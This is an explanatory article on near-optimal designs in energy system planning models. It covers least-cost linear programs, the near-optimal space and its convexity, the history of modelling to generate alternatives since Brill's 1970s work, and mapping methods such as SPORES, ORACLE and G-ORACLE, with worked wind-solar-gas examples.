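# Near-Optimal Designs in Energy and Infrastructure Planning: How Many There Are and What Choosing Among Them Costs

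## What is a least-cost planning model, and what counts as near-optimal?

A capacity-expansion model is a computer model for planning energy infrastructure. It uses assumptions about future demand, fuel prices, technology costs and policy to calculate which power stations, storage and transmission lines to build, and how to run them, so that supply meets demand at the lowest system cost. System cost is usually a year's share of the investment plus a year's operating expenses. The design with the lowest system cost under one set of assumptions is the cost-optimal design, and studies usually report only that design for each scenario. Designs that cost only a few percent more are called near-optimal, and some may use a very different mix of technologies.

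Governments and grid operators use these models to plan investments, and international organisations use them to produce published analyses that shape debate worldwide (Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025, *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*). The U.S. Department of Energy (2016) noted growing interest from state energy offices and environmental agencies, which wanted to interpret other groups' results and sometimes to start modelling themselves. Widely used software includes PyPSA, TIMES, Calliope and OSeMOSYS.

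### Inputs, decisions and results

ReEDS, the Regional Energy Deployment System, is a large working example. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Model Documentation* (2026) describes a model of the electricity supply of the contiguous United States, by default in 132 regions. Its inputs include:

- every existing generating unit and the projects already under way
- projected demand in each region
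- fuel prices, and the cost of building and running each technology
- the wind, sun, water and geothermal heat available at each location
- the capacity of the transmission links between regions
- emission limits and state rules on renewable energy

The model then selects what to build and retire in each region together with how much to run each plant. How much of the year a gas plant operates is therefore calculated rather than assumed. To keep the problem small enough to solve, ReEDS normally represents a year by typical days or weeks plus the periods of greatest stress on the grid. It moves forward in steps of a few years, typically to 2050, and the decisions in each step don't account for later changes in markets or policy. Other models design the system for a single target year without modeling the years before it.

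The Department of Energy has used ReEDS for national studies of wind, solar, hydropower and transmission. The National Laboratory of the Rockies lists many caveats for the model, including that it assumes perfect coordination across the whole system and leaves out individual investors, contracts and non-economic decisions. DeCarolis, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* that models of this kind implicitly assume an all-knowing social planner who allocates everyone's resources.

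### The linear program

Most large planning models are linear programs, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are linear. Doubling a wind farm doubles its cost and its output, and no term multiplies one decision by another. In compact form the problem is

minimize c·x subject to Ax ≤ b.

Here x lists all the decisions, both the capacities to build and the output of every plant in every time step. The list c gives the unit cost of each decision, so c·x is the system cost. Each row of the matrix A, with the matching entry of b, expresses one limit.

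Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, write out the rows for a model of the European power system. A wind farm's output in a given hour cannot exceed its capacity multiplied by the share of that capacity which the weather allows. The energy in a store equals what it held before, less standing losses, plus what went in and minus what came out, with a loss each way. At each location local generation, storage and transmission flows must balance demand in every time step. Total carbon dioxide emissions must stay under a cap. (An equation such as the demand balance fits the form Ax ≤ b as a pair of inequalities.)

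A turbine requires a single large payment, while fuel is a continuing expense, so modellers convert the construction cost into a yearly charge, as if it were a loan repaid over the asset's life. For a construction cost K, a life of n years and an interest rate r, the yearly charge is K·r/(1 − (1 + r)^−n). With Neumann and Brown's figures for onshore wind (1,330 euros per kilowatt, 25 years, 4%), this is about 85 euros per kilowatt each year, and they add 33 euros for fixed maintenance.

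Linearity is a compromise for speed. Neumann and Brown's model, with 100 locations and 4,380 two-hour steps, took 6.5 hours on average to solve once, and the problem would be far harder without linearity. But a linear model can build an unrealistically small power station, because nothing in it enforces a minimum size. Linear models also tend to give the whole market to the cheapest option. According to DeCarolis and colleagues, some modellers prevent this with growth limits or market-share caps that lack a strong empirical basis.

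### A region with two technologies

A simple example shows the all-or-nothing behaviour. A region needs 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. Wind power costs 50 euros per megawatt-hour and solar power costs 51. One TWh is a million megawatt-hours, so if w and s are the yearly outputs of wind and solar in TWh, the system cost in millions of euros is 50w + 51s. The problem is to minimize this cost subject to w + s = 100, with neither output below zero. Substituting w = 100 − s gives a cost of 5,000 + s. The cost is therefore lowest when all the electricity comes from wind, at 5 billion euros, and each TWh moved from wind to solar adds 1 million euros.

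| Wind (TWh) | Solar (TWh) | System cost (billion euros) | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 5.000 | 0% |
| 75 | 25 | 5.025 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 50 | 5.050 | 1% |
| 25 | 75 | 5.075 | 1.5% |
| 0 | 100 | 5.100 | 2% |

The cost-optimal design is all wind, but replacing every turbine with solar panels would raise the cost by 2%. A reader who saw only the cost-optimal design might wrongly conclude that solar power has no place in the region.

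The example omits weather and storage, so it treats a unit of solar power at noon in July as a perfect substitute for a unit of wind power on a January night. No real model does that. When timing matters, the cost of one more unit of solar depends on how much solar the system already has.

### Slack and the near-optimal space

The slack, written ε, is the percentage by which a design may exceed the minimum system cost. If v* is that minimum, the near-optimal space is the set

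F(ε) = { x : Ax ≤ b and c·x ≤ (1 + ε)v* }.

A near-optimal design must satisfy every constraint of the original model and also stay within a budget. It therefore meets the same demand and emissions requirements as the optimum, at slightly higher cost. Modelling to generate alternatives (MGA) is the family of methods that impose this budget and then search for designs that differ from the optimum and from one another.

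In the example, 1% slack gives a budget of 5.05 billion euros, which allows up to 50 TWh of solar, and 2% slack gives 5.1 billion, which allows every mix. When large changes in a design change its cost so little, modellers call the optimum flat.

Raising the slack can add designs but never remove them, so a claim about what a system "needs" is meaningful only if it specifies the slack. At 1% slack, every near-optimal design for the region includes at least 50 TWh of wind, which makes wind a must-have, an investment present in every near-optimal design. At 2%, some near-optimal designs have no wind, so it is no longer a must-have. A must-avoid is an investment that appears in no near-optimal design at the given slack. Choosing the slack means judging how much people would pay for other benefits. Lombardi and colleagues report that studies usually default to a value between 2% and 20%, with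 only limited support from British history and pilot studies with stakeholders.

### Projection onto a few key variables

Nobody can inspect F(ε) directly. In the European model of van Greevenbroek, Grochowicz and colleagues (2023), in *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility*, x has well over a million entries, most of them operating decisions for a single time step and of no interest to a minister. Analysts therefore describe the space in a handful of totals, the key variables. If the matrix S adds up the relevant entries of x, the projected space is

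Z(ε) = { z : z = Sx for some x in F(ε) }.

Van Greevenbroek and colleagues keep eight totals: investment in solar, onshore wind, offshore wind and hydrogen infrastructure, each inside and outside a chosen region of Europe. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (2025) describes a participatory project in the Arctic town of Longyearbyen that used five totals, one for each slider participants could move.

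The words "for some x" in the definition mean that a point z belongs to the projected space if at least one complete design has those totals and stays within the budget. Other designs with the same totals may be far too expensive, for example because they put the turbines where the wind is weak. *G-ORACLE* (Hajikazemi and Steinke, 2026) defines a function v(z), the lowest system cost at which any design achieves the totals z. For a linear program, this function is shaped like a bowl with the optimum at its lowest point, and a flat optimum means that the bowl has a wide, shallow floor. The projected near-optimal space is the set of totals z for which v(z) is at most (1 + ε)v*.

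### What convexity guarantees

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The near-optimal space of a linear program is convex. If two designs x₁ and x₂ both satisfy Ax ≤ b and cost at most (1 + ε)v*, any weighted average λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with λ between 0 and 1, does too. The average is therefore near-optimal, and since projection only adds up entries, Z(ε) is convex as well.

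If an analyst has found the near-optimal designs with the least and the most solar, varying λ from one end of its range to the other takes the solar total through every value in between. Neumann and Brown conclude that two runs of the model, one minimizing a technology and one maximizing it, establish that every total from the minimum to the maximum is attainable. In the example at 1% slack, the runs return 0 and 50 TWh of solar, so 23 or 41.7 TWh needs no further check. The guarantee covers only the total; for example, a near-optimal design exists with any given amount of European wind power in the range, but not for every way of dividing that amount among countries.

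A planner also cannot pick a value from each technology's range independently. At 2% slack, the example allows 0 to 100 TWh of wind and 0 to 100 TWh of solar. But zero of both leaves the region without electricity, and 100 TWh of both costs 10.1 billion euros and produces twice what the region needs. The mistake is obvious with two technologies but easy to make with eight, especially when a bar chart shows each range separately. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives* that readers may think the full ranges are achievable simultaneously, when fixing one value narrows the ranges left for the others. Lombardi and colleagues give the example of onshore and offshore wind, where a system may be able to do without either one because the other can replace it, but still needs at least one of them.

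A mixture of half of one plan and half of another costs at most the average of the two. It can cost less, because the operator may be able to run the combined fleet more cheaply than by averaging the two plans' schedules. Lau and colleagues use this property to generate new plans in seconds without rerunning the full model.

All of this requires decisions that can take any value on a continuous scale. Some capacity-expansion models include whole-number decisions, such as whether to build a particular reactor. The guarantee fails in these models because the midpoint between a plan with the reactor and a plan without it would include half a reactor, which can't be built.

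### Two kinds of uncertainty

A cost-optimal design can mislead because the model's input data are wrong or because the model itself is wrong. DeCarolis and colleagues at the Energy Information Administration distinguish parametric uncertainty, which is doubt about input data such as the price of gas in 2040, from structural uncertainty, which is doubt about how well the equations and the objective represent the real world. Sinha (2024), in *Diverse Solutions in Energy System Optimization*, gives nuclear power as an example of structural uncertainty. The cheapest plan may include nuclear power, but the public may refuse it, and there is no good equation for public acceptance.

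Sensitivity analysis is the usual response to parametric uncertainty. The analyst changes an input, solves the model again, and compares the optimal designs. Near-optimal analysis holds the inputs fixed and looks at what other designs the budget allows. The two can give very different results for the same system. Let the price of solar in the example vary from 45 to 55 euros, and solve the problem a thousand times. The answer is all wind above 50 euros and all solar below 50, and a mix can appear only if the prices tie exactly. The thousand runs thus yield two designs, while a single near-optimal analysis at 2% slack finds the full range of mixes between them. Van Greevenbroek and colleagues note more generally that designs from a sensitivity analysis need not represent the near-optimal space of the baseline model, or even lie in it.

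That does not make the older method redundant. If solar turns out to cost 49 euros instead of 51, the optimum switches from all wind to all solar. At 2% slack, the near-optimal space barely changes, since it still allows up to 98 TWh of wind. At 1% slack, the old and new spaces have no designs in common, because the old one allowed at most 50 TWh of solar and the new one requires at least 51. A slack that is small relative to the uncertainty in costs offers little protection against it, so Neumann and Brown treat near-optimal analysis as a complement to parametric methods.

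The two kinds of uncertainty are also less distinct than their definitions suggest. DeCarolis, Babaee and colleagues (2019) note in *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* that a near-optimal design can equally well be seen as the result of changing the cost coefficients in the objective. For example, an even split between wind and solar costs 1% more than the optimum at the stated prices, but it is optimal if the two prices are equal.

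The method only partly addresses structural uncertainty. It helps when the objective is incomplete, because a design that costs 1% more may do better on something the model leaves out, such as land use or public support. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) says the method addresses one structural uncertainty, the alternatives that a single optimum hides, but finds no particular tool for structural uncertainty in general, except perhaps comparing whole models. The budget loosens the objective but leaves the equations unchanged, so any error in them affects every design in the space. At 2% slack, the wind-and-solar example allows an all-solar region with no electricity after dark, because no equation in the model represents the night.

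## Why did planners begin to look beyond the cheapest plan?

Planners began looking for near-optimal plans in the 1970s, for sewers, floodplains and suburban land, and energy modellers followed three decades later. Engineers were already applying least-cost optimization to public projects, but the results did not win wide acceptance. *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making* (Liebman, 1976) attributes this to the problems themselves, which were often ill-defined, with fuzzy constraints and several vague objectives.

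In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979), E. Downey Brill, a civil engineer at the University of Illinois, wanted planners to use models to produce alternatives, help people evaluate them and prompt new ideas. He thought it was a mistake to expect "the answer" from a model. Viens, Skolfield and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough*, trace a separate line of work on alternative solutions back to Paris, an agricultural economist working in the 1970s, but energy modellers took their methods and vocabulary from Brill.

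### Objectives nobody has written down

A planning model covers only the objectives that someone has stated and measured, which usually means cost. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, give three reasons why other objectives are left out: they may be qualitative, nobody may have thought of them yet, or decision-makers may not have revealed them. Brill also argued that many plans score almost the same on the modelled objectives but differ drastically in what would be built. Some of those plans may then be much better than others on the missing objectives, and there is no particular reason to expect the model's optimum to be one of them. Brill concluded that a model should supply a few very different plans that are all good on the modelled objectives, and that people should judge how well each plan meets the others.

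A little algebra shows how far such a search has to reach. Let c(x) be the modelled cost of plan x, and let h(x) be the money value of all the harm it does that the model leaves out. The best plan overall, p, has the lowest c + h, and the cheapest plan, o, has the lowest c. Since p is at least as good overall as o,

c(p) + h(p) ≤ c(o) + h(o), and therefore c(p) − c(o) ≤ h(o) − h(p).

When harms the model ignores are counted, the best plan costs more than the cheapest by at most the value of the harm it avoids. If that value is no more than 5% of the minimum cost, the best plan costs at most 5% more than the cheapest. A search limited to that range may miss the plan people want if they would pay 20% more to avoid something the model ignores.

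This calculation assumes that people can put a price on the missing concerns. Brill thought doing so was unwise and that planners should leave the benefits and costs of public programmes in their original units, according to a blog summary of his paper, *Brill ED (1979) Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (2009). The summary also lists income distribution as one of the things that models of the time neglected.

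### Why not model the missing objective?

A planner who knows of a missing objective can add it to the model and use multi-objective optimization to look for the noninferior plans, which later writers call the Pareto front. A plan is inferior if another plan is at least as good on every modelled objective and better on at least one.

The approach could work well in practice. In the same year as Brill's paper, *Development of a Comprehensive Land Use Plan* (1979) described how planners in DuPage County, Illinois, had used a model with several objectives to prepare a plan for the whole county. Thirty-one of the county's 32 municipalities accepted the plan and asked for revisions on only 0.5% of the acreage, even though it halved the area that the communities' own plan had called for in uses that bring in large tax revenues. The communities' plan would have cost $414 million more in development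 and energy.

Brill answered that the longer list of objectives is still incomplete, so the multi-objective analysis may discard the preferred plan. Suppose, for example, that a region has three possible plans for treating its sewage, and its model covers cost and pollution but not the number of homes close to a treatment plant.

| Plan | Yearly cost (million dollars) | Pollution (tonnes) | Homes close to a plant (not modelled) |
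|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 80 | 900 |
| B | 10.8 | 60 | 800 |
| C | 10.3 | 85 | 100 |

Plan C is inferior because A is both cheaper and cleaner. A multi-objective analysis of cost and pollution would therefore keep A and B and drop C, though residents might be willing to pay 3% more and accept 5 more tonnes of pollution to keep the plants away from 800 homes. If the model also counted homes near the plants, C would be noninferior. A search that accepted any plan costing up to 10.5 million dollars and emitting up to 90 tonnes would have kept C even if no one had thought to count homes.

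Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981) add, in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, that computing the whole noninferior set may be impractical with many more than two objectives, and that many of the plans in it hardly differ from one another. One existing technique picked out dissimilar noninferior plans by comparing their scores rather than what they would build. It would treat two plans with nearly equal scores as near-duplicates even if they put the treatment plants in entirely different towns.

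They partly accepted the reply. If looking at the alternatives revealed a forgotten objective that could be quantified, they suggested adding it to the model and generating a new set. They also said that the approach does not apply to problems that an optimization model can define clearly. Viens and colleagues make the same distinction today, recommending multi-objective methods for concerns that are known in advance and can be modeled, and alternative solutions for concerns that are unknown or can't be modeled.

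Viens and colleagues also use a small example to show how much a single-objective model can miss. The model maximizes x over a triangular feasible region with corners at (1, 100), (99, 100) and (100, 1), so its unique optimum is (100, 1). If it later turns out that people also care about y, the point (99, 100) is a hundred times better on y and only 1% worse on x. A multi-objective model would also have found this better point, but only if its builder had known to include y.

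The weak point in Brill's argument is the premise that models nearly always omit something important. He and his colleagues made this plausible for public planning but did not measure how often it holds. The DuPage plan suggests that a model with enough objectives can sometimes produce a plan that satisfies nearly everyone.

### Sewers, housing and floodwater

The first applications tested the other premise, that good plans can differ drastically. The wastewater problem in Chang and colleagues' report is described in the most detail. A region had 15 sources of wastewater, 12 possible sites for treatment plants and 15 possible routes for interceptors, which are large sewers that carry wastewater between sites. The model was used to find which plants and interceptors to build, and how large, at the lowest yearly cost. Each plant and interceptor had a fixed cost only if built, so the model included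 yes-or-no decisions.

The cheapest plan cost 1.917 million dollars a year and used six plants, four of them compulsory, and nine interceptors. Chang and colleagues then capped the cost at 10% above this minimum and used Brill's hop-skip-jump method, which looks for a plan that uses as little as possible of what earlier plans used. The first alternative cost 8% more than the minimum. It had nine plants and seven interceptors, and kept none of the original nine interceptors. It differed from the cheapest plan by 23 changes out of a possible 24, counting each plant or interceptor added or removed as one change. The next alternative had 11 plants and only four interceptors, and used almost all of the 10%.

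They repeated the exercise at two other levels of slack:

| Slack | Plans found, including the cheapest | Treatment plants in each | Changes between the cheapest plan and the first alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 6, 8, 8, 9 | 16 |
| 10% | 3 | 6, 9, 11 | 23 |
| 20% | 3 | 6, 9, 12 | 23 |

Most of the variety was available at 5% slack, and doubling the slack from 10% to 20% added very little. The method found only a small number of plans because of when it stopped, and many more existed. A different search at 10% slack returned 32 plans, and it was not exhaustive either.

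All the alternatives spread treatment over more sites. Chang and colleagues suggest that this might improve water quality or make the water easier to reuse later, but they did not calculate either effect. The sewer study therefore shows that very different plans were affordable, but not whether any of them was better.

Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981) came closer to showing that in *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, a study of flood-prone land in the Hickory Creek watershed in Will County, Illinois. Their model assigned each part of the watershed one of ten land uses: farming, recreation, or one of four densities of urban development, each with or without basins to hold back storm water. The objective was to maximize total economic rent from the land minus flood damage.

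To get alternatives, they added a penalty to the model for repeating earlier decisions. A heavy penalty changed all but two of the land-use decisions and lowered the rent by 11%, and a second round lowered it by 41%. A penalty a tenth as large produced five alternatives, all within 10% of the best rent. In the original plan and one alternative, holding back storm water along most of Spring Creek allowed urban development in the city of Joliet. In the other four, Joliet had to give up that development for the watershed to earn a similar rent.

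The objective did not include the peak flow of water leaving the watershed, which was 20,000 cubic feet per second in the original plan and ranged from 18,000 to 30,000 across the alternatives. That difference could matter more to a town downstream than a few percent of rent. A plan within the slack can still do much worse than the original on something the model ignores, so someone has to look at the alternatives and pick a good one.

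Counts of changed decisions can also exaggerate how different the plans are. Hopkins and colleagues note that a typical change moved to the next higher or lower density, or added or removed storm-water storage. They thought some of the plans might be equally good economically, given likely errors in the data. They wrote that only trials with human problem-solvers could show whether the approach would help people solve real problems.

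Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) used a land-use problem supplied by a regional planning commission. Its linear program already had several objectives, and their method set a target for each one instead of a single cap on cost. The resulting plans met the targets with very different land-use patterns, which they compared by eye and with simple measures. The study also shows that planners can model every objective they know of and still look for alternatives in case they have missed one. Chang's *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Environmental Planning Problems* (1981) extended the work to solid waste disposal.

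### The move into energy

*What is redundant and what is not?* (Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger, 2022) credits Joseph DeCarolis with first applying the method to an energy system model, in 2011. DeCarolis used a deliberately simple model of the U.S. electricity sector. He argued that energy modellers usually responded to uncertainty by building ever larger models and running them for a few detailed scenarios, an approach that often produced little insight. His search followed Brill's closely. It capped the system cost and minimized a weighted sum of the capacities of technologies used in earlier designs, increasing a technology's weight each time it appeared.

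In 2016 DeCarolis and colleagues built the method into Temoa, an open-source energy planning model. They applied it to a simplified, single-region version of the U.S. power sector and part of the country's passenger transport. Because their data were limited, they emphasized the method over the particular energy futures it produced. These two papers showed that the search worked on a small energy model, much as the sewer study had done for water.

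Few energy modellers followed at first. Lombardi and colleagues, in their 2025 review, give several reasons:

- Many decision-makers did not realize how fragile a cost-optimal result can be, and a single answer looked exact.
- Every alternative required another run of the model.
- The people who commissioned studies wanted simple results, and the method produced a large number of designs.
- Early applications varied national totals such as wind capacity, while many real disputes are about where to build.

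The second reason, computing time, became more serious as models grew. In 1981 the sewer model, which had 56 decision variables, took less than three seconds of computer time on average to produce an alternative. Neumann and Brown's European model took 6.5 hours a run, so ten alternatives would take nearly three days. But computing time cannot fully explain why the method spread slowly, because small models like DeCarolis's were available all along.

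Lombardi, Pickering and Pfenninger point out that the early search method also tends to miss designs with very high or very low shares of a technology, even when they are affordable. A modeller who ran it a few times could therefore underestimate the range of available choices.

Publications on near-optimal designs have multiplied in the past few years. Lombardi and colleagues find that since 2020 a growing share of them have introduced new methods as well as applying old ones. Modellers now run many searches in parallel, look explicitly for designs that build in different locations, and mix existing designs to create more. Interactive tools let people filter the results by preference. Even so, Lombardi and colleagues report that relying on a single optimum is still standard practice.

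## How can all the near-optimal designs be mapped?

Analysts map a near-optimal space by running the planning model many times with a cap on its cost. Each run keeps the original constraints and adds the budget, but the objective is now a weighted sum of the key variables instead of the system cost:

minimize d·z subject to z = Sx, Ax ≤ b and c·x ≤ (1 + ε)v*.

The list of weights d is the search direction. With a weight of 1 on solar and 0 on everything else, the run finds the near-optimal design with the least solar, and changing the 1 to −1 finds the design with the most. Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025) point out in *ORACLE* that most methods differ only in how they choose the weights. Each run is about as hard as the original optimization, so the computing time for the map depends mostly on the number of runs.

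The wind-and-solar region shows how the methods work if it can also burn gas, at 52 euros per megawatt-hour. Gas supplies whatever wind (w) and solar (s) do not, so the system cost in millions of euros is

50w + 51s + 52(100 − w − s) = 5,200 − 2w − s.

The cheapest plan is still all wind, at 5 billion euros. A 2% slack allows 5.1 billion, so a plan is near-optimal if 2w + s is at least 100 and w + s is at most 100. On a chart of wind against solar, these plans fill a triangle with three corners:

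| Plan | Wind (TWh) | Solar (TWh) | Gas (TWh) | Above the minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wind | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All solar | 0 | 100 | 0 | 2% |
| Wind and gas | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2% |

Every other near-optimal plan is a mixture of these three corner plans, so finding the corners is enough to map the whole space. In a real model, the analyst cannot see the shape of the space in advance, and each run finds one point on its edge.

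### Choosing the search directions

Hop-skip-jump, which Chang, Brill and Hopkins used on the sewer problem, gives each variable a weight equal to the number of earlier designs that used it. In the example, the first run after the all-wind optimum has a weight of 1 on wind and 0 on solar, so it minimizes wind and returns the all-solar plan. Wind and solar now both have a weight of 1, so the second run minimizes their sum and returns the wind-and-gas plan, which is the last remaining corner.

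Hop-skip-jump does much worse on larger problems. One reason is that it uses counts as weights, and a count can't be negative, so every run searches for less of something and never directly for more. On the small test model in *Funplex* (Funke, Brodnicke and colleagues, 2024), random weights restricted to positive values produced a space less than a tenth the size of the real one. Hop-skip-jump also needs each result to set the next direction, so it can't do runs in parallel. And once every design uses most of the technologies, all the counts rise together and the direction hardly changes.

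The variable minimum and maximum method, which Neumann and Brown used, minimizes and then maximizes each key variable. With n variables it needs at most 2n runs, which can all run at the same time, and it gives the exact range of each variable. It can also test a single claim with few runs. In their 2025 review, Lombardi and colleagues recommend minimizing a technology within a budget before calling it indispensable based on a cost-optimal result.

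Knowing every range does not reveal every combination. In the example, both the all-wind plan and the wind-and-gas plan have no solar, so the run that minimizes solar could return either. If it returns the all-wind plan, four runs will have found only two different plans. Mixing those two would give every split between wind and solar but none of the near-optimal plans that use gas.

The random vector method draws each weight at random between −1 and 1. In many dimensions, two random directions are usually almost at right angles, so the first runs spread out without any planning. The method finds every corner if given unlimited runs. Efficient random generation uses only the weights −1, 0 and 1. It recovers the range of each variable with enough runs, but it can miss a corner that is best only for in-between weights, such as 1 on wind and 0.3 on solar.

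SPORES, short for spatially explicit practically optimal alternatives, combines the minimum and maximum runs with a penalty for repetition. In the version that Turan and colleagues tested, one sequence of runs starts at each variable's minimum and another at its maximum. Later runs in a sequence keep half the weight of that first push and add a second weight to each variable:

average over the sequence so far ÷ |that average − the latest value|.

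This weight is largest for totals that have stayed close to their average, so reducing those totals improves the next run's objective the most. The sequences can run in parallel, but the runs within each sequence must be done one after another.

The method was designed for models with many locations. Penalizing wind capacity at each site, rather than the national total, leads to designs that build in different places. Lombardi and colleagues report in the 2025 review that the best penalties for locations differ from the best ones for national totals. Large models also have a practically infinite number of possible alternatives. Lombardi and colleagues concluded in their 2022 study of SPORES that no realistic amount of computing could find the full variety of both technologies and locations.

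### Letting the known designs set the direction

None of these methods shows how much of the near-optimal space it has missed. Pedersen, Victoria and colleagues (2021) tried to map the whole space in *Modeling all alternative solutions for highly renewable energy systems*. Their method, Modelling All Alternatives, builds the convex hull of the designs found so far, the smallest convex shape that contains them. Because the near-optimal space of a linear program is convex, every design inside the hull is also near-optimal.

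The method then runs the model once for each flat face of the hull, searching straight outward from that face. If near-optimal designs exist beyond the face, the run finds one, and the hull expands to include it. If not, the face is part of the true boundary. Repeating this eventually recovers the whole space, since a linear program's near-optimal space has a finite number of corners.

In the example, suppose the minimum and maximum runs have found only the all-wind and all-solar plans. Their hull is the straight line between them. A search on one side of the line minimizes w + s and finds the wind-and-gas plan. A search on the other side finds nothing new. Adding the wind-and-gas plan expands the hull to the full triangle, and searches from its three sides confirm that it is complete.

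Pedersen and colleagues applied the method to a model of the European electricity system with 30 countries, a 95% cut in carbon dioxide emissions and 10% slack. This took 244 model runs of up to 15 minutes each. Computing the hull itself is the difficult step, because the work grows steeply with the number of key variables. A 64-core computer with 500 gigabytes of memory could not handle more than ten variables. Turan and colleagues put the practical limit at about eight.

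A complicated space may also have too many corners to find them all, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest stopping when the volume of the hull levels off. This test is weak because volume can level off either when the hull is nearly complete or when the latest search directions happen to be poor, and looking at the hull alone won't reveal which. In experiments by Turan and colleagues, growth had slowed for several methods after about 50 runs, although their hulls were different sizes.

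### ORACLE: closing in from both sides

ORACLE adds an upper limit on how much of the near-optimal space a map could be missing. Turan and colleagues keep two regions, one inside that space and one containing it, and bring them together in five steps.

1. Set up the two regions. The inner region contains every mixture of the designs found so far. The outer region is a shape that must contain the whole near-optimal space, such as a box made from the lower and upper limits of each variable.
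2. Find the trial point, which is the point in the outer region furthest from the inner region. The distance between two points is the largest difference in any one variable, so if the variables are capacities, the distance is in gigawatts.
3. Run the planning model, within the budget, to find the near-optimal design closest to the trial point.
4. Add this design to the inner region. If the trial point was not itself near-optimal, slice it off the outer region with a flat cut through the new design.
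5. When the distance in step 2 falls below a chosen tolerance, stop. Otherwise repeat from step 2.

The stopping distance in symbols, with O for the outer region and I for the inner one, is

max over z in O of (min over y in I of ‖z − y‖).

The true near-optimal space contains the inner region and lies within the outer one. No near-optimal design, including those no run has found, can therefore be further from the inner region than the outer region's furthest point is. Each cut removes part of the outer region, and Turan and colleagues show that the process reaches any chosen tolerance in a finite number of iterations.

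The run in step 3 determines the angle of the cut. Solving a linear program also yields dual values, which measure how the result would change if a constraint shifted slightly. Here they measure how the distance would change if the trial point moved, which gives the slope of a plane that separates the trial point from the whole near-optimal space. Turan and colleagues also make an optional second cut. They run the model once more to find the lowest cost at the new design and how quickly cost changes around it, then remove totals that must exceed the budget.

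In the example, suppose again that the minimum and maximum runs returned only the all-wind and all-solar plans. The inner region is the line between them and the outer region is a square, with wind and solar each between 0 and 100 TWh. Without the optional cut, ORACLE finishes in three iterations:

| Iteration | Trial point (wind, solar) | Distance (TWh) | Closest near-optimal plan | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
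| 1 | 0, 0 | 50 | 33.3, 33.3 | 2w + s ≥ 100 |
| 2 | 100, 100 | 50 | 50, 50 | w + s ≤ 100 |
| 3 | 50, 0 | 16.7 | 50, 0 | none |

The first trial point is an all-gas plan, which is too expensive at 4% above the minimum cost, and its cut reproduces the budget limit exactly. The second would generate twice the electricity needed, and its cut reproduces the demand limit. The third is the wind-and-gas plan, which is near-optimal and joins the inner region. The two regions are then identical, so the distance between them is zero.

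Once the regions are close enough, the analyst can explore the key variables without the full planning model. It then takes very little computing to find the plan with the least gas, sample thousands of plans, or intersect this map with one for another weather year.

### G-ORACLE: why the furthest point is a corner

Step 2 is simple on a square but hard in eight dimensions. Each possible trial point has its own closest point in the inner region, so the search contains one optimization inside another. Turan and colleagues convert it into a single problem with yes-or-no variables. Each design found adds more of these variables, which makes the problem slower to solve.

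In 2026, Hajikazemi and Steinke proposed G-ORACLE, which replaces only this step. It relies on a proof that at least one of the furthest points is always a corner of the outer region.

Let f(z) be the distance from a point z to the inner region. Take two points, z₁ and z₂, and their closest points in the inner region, y₁ and y₂. The inner region is convex, so it also contains the midpoint of y₁ and y₂. The distance from this midpoint to the midpoint of z₁ and z₂ is at most the average of f(z₁) and f(z₂). The same holds for any other weighted average, so f is convex.

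Now write any point z in the outer region as a weighted average of the region's corners v₁, …, vₖ, with weights λ₁, …, λₖ that add up to 1. By convexity,

f(z) ≤ λ₁f(v₁) + … + λₖf(vₖ) ≤ the largest of f(v₁), …, f(vₖ).

No point in the region is further away than the furthest corner, so G-ORACLE lists the corners, calculates how far away each one is and picks the furthest. At the start of the example, the square's four corners are 50, 0, 0 and 50 TWh from the inner line, so G-ORACLE can pick either of the corners at 50 TWh.

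A new cut removes some corners and creates others where it crosses the region's edges. G-ORACLE updates its list of corners instead of rebuilding it. For each surviving corner, it quickly checks whether the newest design could have changed that corner's distance. This check avoided recalculating the distance in 98.7% of cases.

Hajikazemi and Steinke tested both versions on a model of the European power system with 34 countries, eight key variables and 5% slack. G-ORACLE's search for a trial point took at most 7 seconds in each of 247 iterations, and about five and a half minutes in total. The original ORACLE's search took more than 8 hours at iteration 94, when the gap between the regions was still 7.7% of each variable's range. The outer region had about 138,000 corners at the end, compared with a theoretical worst case of about 2.7 billion.

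From iteration 58 onwards in the European test, the search in step 2 took longer than an iteration's two typical model runs. Turan and colleagues had expected the search to take a negligible share of the time in larger models, because each run of the planning model would take so much longer. Solver settings may explain some of the difference, since Turan and colleagues had stopped each search after ten minutes and accepted approximate answers.

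G-ORACLE's map still takes a long time to compute and is fairly coarse. The two model runs in each iteration had median times of 232 and 159 seconds, so 247 iterations would take roughly 27 hours. The run stopped when the gap was 4% of each variable's range, which is about 12 gigawatts of onshore wind and 44 gigawatts of fixed solar panels. The guarantee also depends on accurate arithmetic. One software library that Hajikazemi and Steinke tried lost most of the corners through rounding errors and sometimes gave too small a gap, which could make a search stop too early.

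### What the benchmarks found

Turan and colleagues compared ORACLE with five other methods on a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050. They chose a model that could be solved in under a minute, set the slack at 10% and used six key variables: the capacities of solar, wind, nuclear, coal with carbon capture, and gas with and without carbon capture. They left out Modelling All Alternatives because it requires so much computation.

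ORACLE narrowed the gap to 1 gigawatt in 30 iterations and to 0.1 gigawatts in 144. No other method narrowed its gap to 1 gigawatt in 200 iterations. Comparing by iteration somewhat favors ORACLE, because each of its iterations can include two runs of the planning model, while the other methods need only one. But ORACLE's first 30 iterations still needed far fewer than 200 runs.

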